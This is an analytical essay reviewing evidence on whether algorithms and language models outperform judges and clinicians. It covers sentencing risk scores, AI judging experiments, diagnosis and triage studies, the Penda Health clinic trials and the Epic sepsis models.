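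Some of an algorithm's measured advantage may come from its freedom from elections and press coverage rather than from better judgment. If so, a court might get part of the benefit by protecting judges who follow a sensible guideline, without handing over any authority. Removing recommendations to release people may also lead to fewer releases. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed its release recommendations, although the agency changed the predictions at the same time.

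### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing. The legislature wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, and the tool recommended other punishments for some of them. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, studied how judges used the score.

Judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, and its influence declined over time. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed its advice on diversion. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but there would have been slightly more reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac assumed that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score, so their result also has the problem of hidden outcomes.

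Even if the simulation is exactly right, it shows only that Virginia could have reduced imprisonment with a small increase in crime, not that the tool sentences better than the judges. That tradeoff looks good by the legislature's own aim, but someone who thinks the offenders deserved prison anyway will see it as bad, and more data wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

Judges' departures from the tool are just as hard to evaluate. Age, employment and marital status all predicted whether a judge would be more lenient than the tool advised. A judge who gives a young offender a lighter sentence may be underestimating the risk, or may know the risk and think that young people deserve less punishment, and the ruling doesn't show which. Race also predicted longer sentences for Black offenders, but the law gives judges no reason to punish them more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign of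 possible bias. I find it the strongest argument for scores in sentencing because nearly everyone agrees that race should not affect the result, although unrecorded differences between cases could explain some of the disparity.

In a 2019 review of 22 studies, Viljoen and colleagues found that courts locked people up less often after adopting risk tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. At that ratio, a court that had locked up half of a group would lock up about 39% afterwards. Reoffending also fell a little. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. Courts also often change other things when they adopt a risk tool.

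### Language models and the letter of the law

Risk scores predict behaviour, but judges still decide how the law applies. Language models can write the whole ruling, so researchers have begun giving them the same cases as judges. The human baseline came from two older experiments.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 31 federal judges to decide a simulated war crimes appeal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but affirmance rates differed by 45% between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann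 and Klöhn, 2024) compared these judges with 91 students from elite law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, behaved like the students. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) found that precedent strongly affected its rulings and sympathy did not, and that changing its instructions didn't make it rule like the judges.

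The other experiment, by Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. It found at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions, and this time no effect of sympathy. An earlier version by Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described language models taking on a problem of this type, in which a court must work out which jurisdiction's law applies. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

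Where a rule settles the question, I think this does make the models better judges, at least at that part of the job. A judge who ignores a legal cap on damages has made an error, and the losing party is entitled to complain. Consistency also has value of its own, since it is hard to see what legal purpose is served when magistrates rule differently on similar cases. In Harris County two magistrates often do, and Manchanda and colleagues found one pair who disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under.

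Posner is more doubtful, and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this view, experienced judges bend rules because they understand when a rule produces a bad result, while the models have learned only the official account of how judges decide. This is a serious argument, but the war crimes experiment is an awkward example of it. If the judges were exercising mercy, they left it out of their reasons, so nobody could review it or apply it to the next defendant. But the precedent was weak, and a good judge might have been right to give it little weight. The experiment measured what influenced the judges and GPT-4o. It shows that GPT-4o was more legalistic, but it can't show which was right more often because there was no correct verdict to score them against.

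Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the balance between law and justice more directly, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Lay people and legal professionals weighed the two against each other. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Prompting the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, helped only somewhat.

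Those models are now old, and newer ones may be less rigid. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark published in October, classifies each ruling by whether it is closest to a preferred judgment, a rigid application of the rules, or discretion without a legal basis. GPT-5.6 came closest to the preferred judgment in about 94% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 84%. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, did so in 34%, and it erred towards unfounded discretion more than twice as often as towards rigidity. But when a sentence is contested, these scores only measure agreement with the people who wrote the preferred judgments, and other competent lawyers might have written different ones.

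Two perfectly consistent machines can still disagree, so consistency can't settle such questions. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. A court that adopted either model would get uniform answers, but its choice of supplier would commit it to one side of a question lawyers have debated for generations.

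In the largest field trial of a language model in the courts, judges still made the rulings. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to one of three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and to help with drafting. In a district with a typical share of judges who had both the tool and the specific training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, so working faster doesn't seem to have made rulings obviously worse. But whether the losing side appeals depends on whether it can afford to and expects to win, so a wrong decision against someone who can't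 afford a lawyer may never reach a higher court.

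## Do machines judge medical cases better than doctors on paper?

Unlike a contested sentence, a diagnosis can usually be checked against a correct answer once later tests come back. Researchers can therefore give a doctor and a machine the same early notes and see which of them names the disease. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the Boston study that *Science* published in April, is the best-known comparison of this kind.

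The study included six experiments. Five tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on written cases. The sixth tested o1, the full version released that December, on records of real emergency patients.

| Written cases | Number | o1-preview | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 143 | Listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% | On 70 shared cases, exact or very close in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4 |
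| Virtual patients, marked on how well the answer set out its reasoning | 20 | Perfect score on 78 of 80 answers | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| What to do next for a patient (management) | 5 | Median score 89% | GPT-4 42%, physicians with GPT-4 41%, physicians without it 34% |
| Diagnostic cases kept unpublished | 6 | Median score 97% | GPT-4 92%, physicians with GPT-4 76%, physicians without it 74% |
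| Chance of disease before and after a test | 5 | About as accurate as GPT-4 | Estimates from 553 practitioners varied much more |

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the model outperformed physicians in every experiment. That claim is too strong for the unpublished cases. The model led physicians without GPT-4 by an estimated 20 points, but six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval runs from just below zero to 41 points.

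The headlines also left out the result for what doctors call "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which could kill or badly harm the patient if overlooked. From the opening information on 18 of the virtual patients, o1-preview identified a median of 92% of these diagnoses. That was not significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents (doctors still in training), but 18 cases are too few to show that they performed equally well. For anyone most concerned about missed emergencies, this result matters more than the other diagnostic scores.

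The machine's biggest lead came in the management cases, where it scored 89% and doctors scored 34%. Some of that lead may reflect more thorough written answers, because the graders awarded points from a checklist and doctors may leave obvious steps unwritten. Thoroughness probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap, though, since GPT-4 also writes at length and scored only 42%.

Physicians using GPT-4 scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggested, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that the doctors may have deferred to the machine without realising it. But on the unpublished cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians using it scored 76%, which is hard to explain if they were copying its answers.

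*LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a less favourable study of written cases. The 21 models tested did fairly well on final diagnosis and management but were consistently weak at differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms. The two studies' findings may differ because they used different scoring. Brodeur and colleagues gave full marks to any list that contained the true diagnosis, but a doctor also needs the list to include the other illnesses worth ruling out.

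### Seventy-six patients in Boston

The emergency-room experiment used 76 patients sampled at random from two weeks at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The researchers took each patient's record at three points: at triage by a nurse, after an emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses.

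Two other attending physicians read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and settled the final diagnosis. They then scored every list blind from 0 to 5, where 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close. The blinding worked well, since one rater answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
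|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, the model led one physician by nine patients and the other by 13. By admission, it led the better physician by two, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages.

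The two raters gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists, or 54%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. Some of the disagreements don't affect the results, because a list that one rater scored 4 and the other scored 5 counts as a success either way. The raters didn't know which lists the machine had written, so the disagreements don't suggest that they favoured it, and random marking errors tend to shrink a real gap rather than create one. But whether a list was "very close to the right diagnosis" is partly a matter of opinion, and a different pair of raters could have moved each percentage, including the 67.1%, by several points.

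The choice of patients limits the result more than the scoring does. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues report sampling only patients admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. Emergency departments also see many people who turn out to have nothing serious, but the study includes none of the patients who were sent home. It therefore can't show how often the model would suggest a dangerous illness for someone who is well. The scoring wouldn't have caught such errors anyway, since a list with one right diagnosis and four wrong ones could still get full marks. On a ward, each wrong suggestion might lead to a scan or a blood test.

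The inputs also contained many judgments that clinicians had already made. The triage record included the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis, and the later records included the treating doctors' assessments. The two physicians read the same material, so the comparison was still fair in this respect, but the model's 81.6% at admission partly measures how well it used those judgments.

Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, says in *Fortune* that this happened "in the ER". *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects that the two physicians were internists, not emergency doctors. The objection is fair to make about the headlines, but it may not matter much to the result. These patients were headed for internists' wards, so internists were a reasonable choice for guessing their diagnoses. Nobody has shown that emergency doctors reading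 the same notes would have done better or worse.

Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The experiment supports this if "works" means that the model can name diagnoses from real notes. Rodman was more careful in Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026), where he said that deploying the model would not by itself improve patient care. He thinks models are good at combining information that a physician has gathered, but not at examining patients or hearing the hesitation in their voices.

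Outside experts mostly praised the study and worried about how people would use it. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that the press release was too optimistic, because the task was to write a second opinion, not to manage a patient in real time. Xing pointed out that the researchers hadn't analysed which patients the model got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English, the average would hide it. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary but thought it told us little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in London. (Faisal leads a project to build a rival medical model.)

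Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this. They used only text, tested only internal and emergency medicine, and covered six of the dozens of aspects of clinical reasoning. They call the emergency-room experiment a proof of concept and ask for prospective trials.

### A diagnosis is not a place in the queue

Triage is the judgment of how long a patient can safely wait. Public emergency departments in Hong Kong, for example, sort patients into five categories, with target waits of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes before treatment. The Manchester Triage System and the Emergency Severity Index are similar scales used elsewhere. Two patients with the same disease may belong in different categories. The Boston experiment didn't test this sorting, and the model was given a nurse's urgency rating with the other facts.

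Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent category than they need, and over-triage means giving them a more urgent one. Under-triage can kill the patient. Over-triage makes other patients wait longer when the department is full, so a machine that rated everyone urgent would be useless.

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, on triage, using 236 cases from a Hong Kong hospital. In one setup, the model had only the triage nurse's notes and a short table of category definitions. In the other, it could also look up the official triage guidelines and similar cases from a database of 3,000. Senior nurses agreed on the right category for each patient without seeing the one originally assigned.

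With the categories grouped into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, the model alone under-triaged 4 patients and over-triaged 68. The same model under-triaged 3 and over-triaged 30 when it had the guidelines and past cases. Most of the improvement was a drop in over-triage, and it came from the added reference material.

Wong and Wong describe the full system as comparable to an expert because it agreed with the senior nurses' final answer (0.902, where 1 is perfect) at least as well as two of those nurses agreed with each other (0.887). This comparison favours the machine, because the final answer is easier to match than one nurse's opinion. Two nurses and, where needed, a third had already corrected individual mistakes in it.

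The second test avoids the problem by comparing the machine with the nurses who originally saw the patients, and checking both against what happened to the patients later. Of the 226 patients with follow-up data, 130 turned out to be seriously ill or to need substantial treatment or a hospital bed, and 96 did not.

| | Original nurses | Model alone | Model with guidelines and past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
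| Serious cases rated non-urgent, of 130 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Minor cases rated urgent or immediate, of 96 | 18 | 30 | 19 |
| Weighted harm per 100 patients | 19.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 |

The harm score counts a minor case rated too urgent as 1 and a serious case rated non-urgent as 2, or as 5 if the patient's life was in danger. None of the three put any of the 13 highest-risk patients in the non-urgent queue. The full system had seven fewer cases of under-triage than the nurses and one more of over-triage, so it does worse only if a case of over-triage is more than seven times as bad as a case of under-triage.

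This is encouraging evidence for machines and more relevant to a triage desk than the Boston result, but it comes from one hospital and a handful of patients. The reduction in under-triage was statistically significant, but the difference in the harm score between the full system and the nurses was not. The outcomes also aren't entirely independent of the nurses, because a patient whom a nurse rates as urgent may be more likely to get a drip or a bed, which would make the nurses look better than they were. The machine had an advantage too, because it started from notes the original nurses had written, while those nurses had to assess real people in a working department.

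Whether a machine outperforms clinicians can depend on which model is tested. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same triage category as a physician for 53.1% of patients, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3. A reader could therefore cite the study for or against machines by choosing which model to report. The study also treats the physicians' opinion as correct, so a nurse who disagreed with a physician and was right would be counted as wrong.

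### The ChatGPT Health dispute

The most alarming triage result comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, a product for the public that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They made 16 versions of each case, 960 in all, by changing details such as the patient's race and sex. For each version, the program had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

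ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 emergencies (52%), and care that was too urgent in 65% of the cases that could have been managed at home. It often got the diagnosis right. For example, it identified early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. Those answers would have counted as correct on a benchmark that tested only diagnosis.

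But the 64 emergencies were versions of just two illnesses, asthma and ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In the review file published with Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected that the 960 prompts shouldn't count as 960 separate tests if the variations hardly change the answers. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of the 128 versions.

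The format of the test also affected the results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 cases, without the extra variations, to six other models. On the four emergency cases, under-triage was 17% with the original instructions. It was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases by choosing one letter.

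All of the free answers that counted as failures fell into the 24-to-48-hour category. Typically the model had told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department at once if a glucose reading was high or they couldn't take one. The scale has no category for that advice, so some of the 50% comes from the scoring, though Fraile Navarro and colleagues say they can't fully separate this from real changes in what the models recommended. They also tested models other than ChatGPT Health, so their results don't rule out failures in that product.

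The two teams disagree about the right answers as well. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that "no experienced clinician would delay" the cases that ChatGPT Health under-triaged. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought that an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences didn't necessarily need the emergency department. Three physicians set the original answers using published guidelines, and they agreed closely, so one physician's disagreement doesn't overturn those answers. The test gives a reason to worry about ChatGPT Health, but it doesn't show whether people would have triaged the same cases better, because no doctors or nurses took it.

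### What a newer model would change

By late 2026, the models behind most of these results were old. Thomas Buckley, joint first author of the Boston study, said o1's release at the end of 2024 was "kind of like ancient history", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Researchers have since tested several later generations, and scores have tended to rise. Technology Networks reports that overall scores in the 21-model study ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, to 78% for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

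Current models therefore probably diagnose from notes at least as well as the Boston figures show. They may also have fixed the failures found in earlier models, but recent results give reason for doubt. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on questions about breathing problems, 4 of 50 high-risk cases were under-triaged by ChatGPT-5.5, 8 by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 by Grok 4.1.

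Testing a better model doesn't fix the flaws in a study's design. If a 2026 model had scored 90% on the Boston patients, the sample would still include nobody the hospital sent home, and wrong guesses on the lists would still carry no penalty. Some of the written tests also become less useful as models improve. On the unpublished cases, o1-preview already scored 97%, which leaves almost no room to detect an improvement.

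The published puzzles and their answers may have been in a model's training data. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's results on cases from before and after October 2023, when its training data ended. The model found the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the newest of those puzzles dates from September 2024, so all of them could be in the training data of a later model, and researchers would need new cases to run the same check on it.

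## What happened when the tools were tried with live patients?

A model can do well on new written cases without making patients healthier, because a clinic also has to use it and act on its output. Researchers have come closest to testing this at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. They studied one tool, AI Consult, first through ratings of clinicians' notes and then in a randomised trial that measured patients' health.

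AI Consult runs inside the clinics' record system. As a clinician types, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the entries and shows a signal: green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician can ignore, or red for a warning they have to acknowledge. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training rather than a medical degree.

### Better notes in Nairobi

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the seven-week main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without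 it.

OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and chose the raters. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. As in the Boston study, that would tend to hide a real difference. The raters also saw only the notes, which is a bigger concern because clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, with a median of about 600 characters by the end compared with 490. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer looks the same on paper as one who never asked, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

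Judging from the figures, raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it said they weren't feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't respond to the calls, so these percentages are rough. Even so, most of the errors either did no noticeable harm within eight days or weren't really errors.

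### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the next test, run at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

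Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes. They had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and the same was true of treatment plans. But treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

The raw odds of failure were therefore about 8% higher with the tool. In the main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77). The reversal is most likely because the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients, and each clinic had only about six. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%, respectively.

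An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X, sicker patients | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic Y, healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined totals make it look harmful because most of the patients it was used on attend the clinic where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion, and the trial's adjustment does roughly that.

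The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends more heavily on a statistical model than it would in a balanced trial. One clinic, Kawangware, had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other, which left little to compare directly. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these aren't 14 independent confirmations, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

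The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which is consistent with anything from a large benefit (13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients) to a small harm (one more). The best estimate was five fewer, which would be well worth having. This result doesn't show that the tool makes no difference. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, or $8 per failure avoided if the best estimate is right, before the costs of software and staff.

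The trial was too small to confirm such a benefit. Its planners had aimed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would have taken roughly 36,000 patients under their assumptions about clustering and dropout. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 17 patients in the group without the tool and 14 in the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues say detecting modest differences in events this rare could take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the senior researchers, gave a figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

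Alastair Denniston, another researcher on the trial, offers an explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many patients in primary care have illnesses that clear up on their own, so even much better reasoning may barely change their outcomes. That is plausible, but if better plans were reaching patients, prescriptions and diagnoses should change first. The trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the care of high blood pressure and malnutrition, though some of these comparisons involved too few patients to rule one out. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient.

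### Doctors who read the notes and doctors who saw the patients

A study in Kano, Nigeria, tested whether notes are a good way to judge care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, asked 21 community health workers to examine 660 patients at two clinics. For each patient, the health worker drafted a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient from scratch, provided the treatment and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

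The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. Academic physicians who read the notes for 59 of the patients also thought the plans had improved, but the physicians who had examined the patients mostly didn't.

| | Academic reviewers, 59 patients | On-site physicians, same 59 patients | On-site physicians, about 450 patients |
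|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the assisted plan less harmful | 38% | 34% | 29% |
| Thought the unassisted plan less harmful | 13% | 41% | 26% |
| Change in share of plans with any error | 16 points lower | 4 points lower | 1 point lower |

Only the academic reviewers' results were statistically clear. Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the first plan very harmful or the revision a big change, for better or worse. The sample therefore shows how the two groups of doctors differ on difficult cases, not how much the tool helps a typical patient.

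Laboratory results showed that, after the model's feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They added 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive. When researchers offered the test to adults with relevant symptoms, about 11% of the eligible group had anaemia, so the model did no better than chance at picking whom to test. The feedback did not clearly increase the share of patients who would have received the right treatment for any of the three conditions.

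Much of the disagreement between the doctors seems to have been over high blood pressure. The model's feedback led health workers to address it, and the academic reviewers gave the revised plans more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The researchers had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. The academic reviewers may still have been right, since they had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. They also compared each plan with their own, which could have made them undervalue a good plan that differed from it.

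A doctor's reading of the record is therefore weak ground truth for judging a tool that changes the record. In Kenya and Nigeria, the clinicians whose care was under review had also written most of the evidence. Advice from a language model can make a note more complete and better reasoned without changing the patient's treatment. The difference between assisted and unassisted notes is then real, but part of it is a difference in documentation rather than care.

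Reviewers who rely on notes can also miss a tool's benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate, Njeri listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the prompt, the note might have described an ordinary cold, and a reviewer could easily have marked it as correct. These problems affected the Boston emergency-room study less because its reviewers could check later visits and test results, but they were still limited to what someone had recorded.

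### The sepsis alarm

Hospitals had already learned a similar lesson from an older kind of tool. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that used patients' records to warn of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, and Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

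*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of only 0.63. At the usual alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of its alerts were correct (its positive predictive value), according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Since 7% of the stays involved sepsis, these figures imply that the model raised an alert in nearly one stay in five.

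Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses better. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and it couldn't have raised the AUC. Later studies reached much the same result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three of them and found an AUC of 0.65.

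Part of the gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the doctor may learn nothing new from an alarm based on that order.

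In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The first version ran silently on the same patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
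| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version is clearly better. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only warnings that came before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a blood lactate test, which are early signs that someone suspects sepsis. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. This is evidence that it can detect some cases first, but the study didn't measure how many cases the clinicians caught before the model did.

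These figures are also per visit, but nurses and doctors have to respond to individual alerts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. When Wong and colleagues evaluated every prediction over those 12 hours, rather than each visit once, the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many researchers judge such models per patient, which can hide such a drop.

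The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. The model isn't reliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Hospitals have been slow to change the tools they use in response to evidence. In August 2025, four years after the first critical study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original version. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the new version saves lives.

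### When patients question the chatbot themselves

People now ask chatbots about their symptoms without involving a clinician. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test behind the ChatGPT Health dispute had stopped the program from asking questions, which it can do in ordinary use. But ordinary conversation has its own problems, which an Oxford-led team measured in a randomised study.

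In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

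The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3% when given the full description directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants often left out important details, and when a model did suggest the right condition, they didn't always include it in their answer. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patient, but those conversations didn't predict how badly real people would do. The participants weren't ill, and someone in pain might describe it more fully or less clearly than someone working from a card. The models are also old now. A newer model that asks better questions could close much of the gap, but a developer would have to test that with people.

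### Where the benefit gets lost

Benchmarks usually supply curated information, while a tool in a clinic has only what someone has asked about and typed in. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the health workers' descriptions of symptoms and findings with the physicians' own. The model's advice about laboratory tests moved closer to what the physicians had ordered. But the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's, so poor information was only part of the problem.

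A model can be less accurate in a different patient population, even if the data are complete. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. With the second version, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far too many alarms or far too few.

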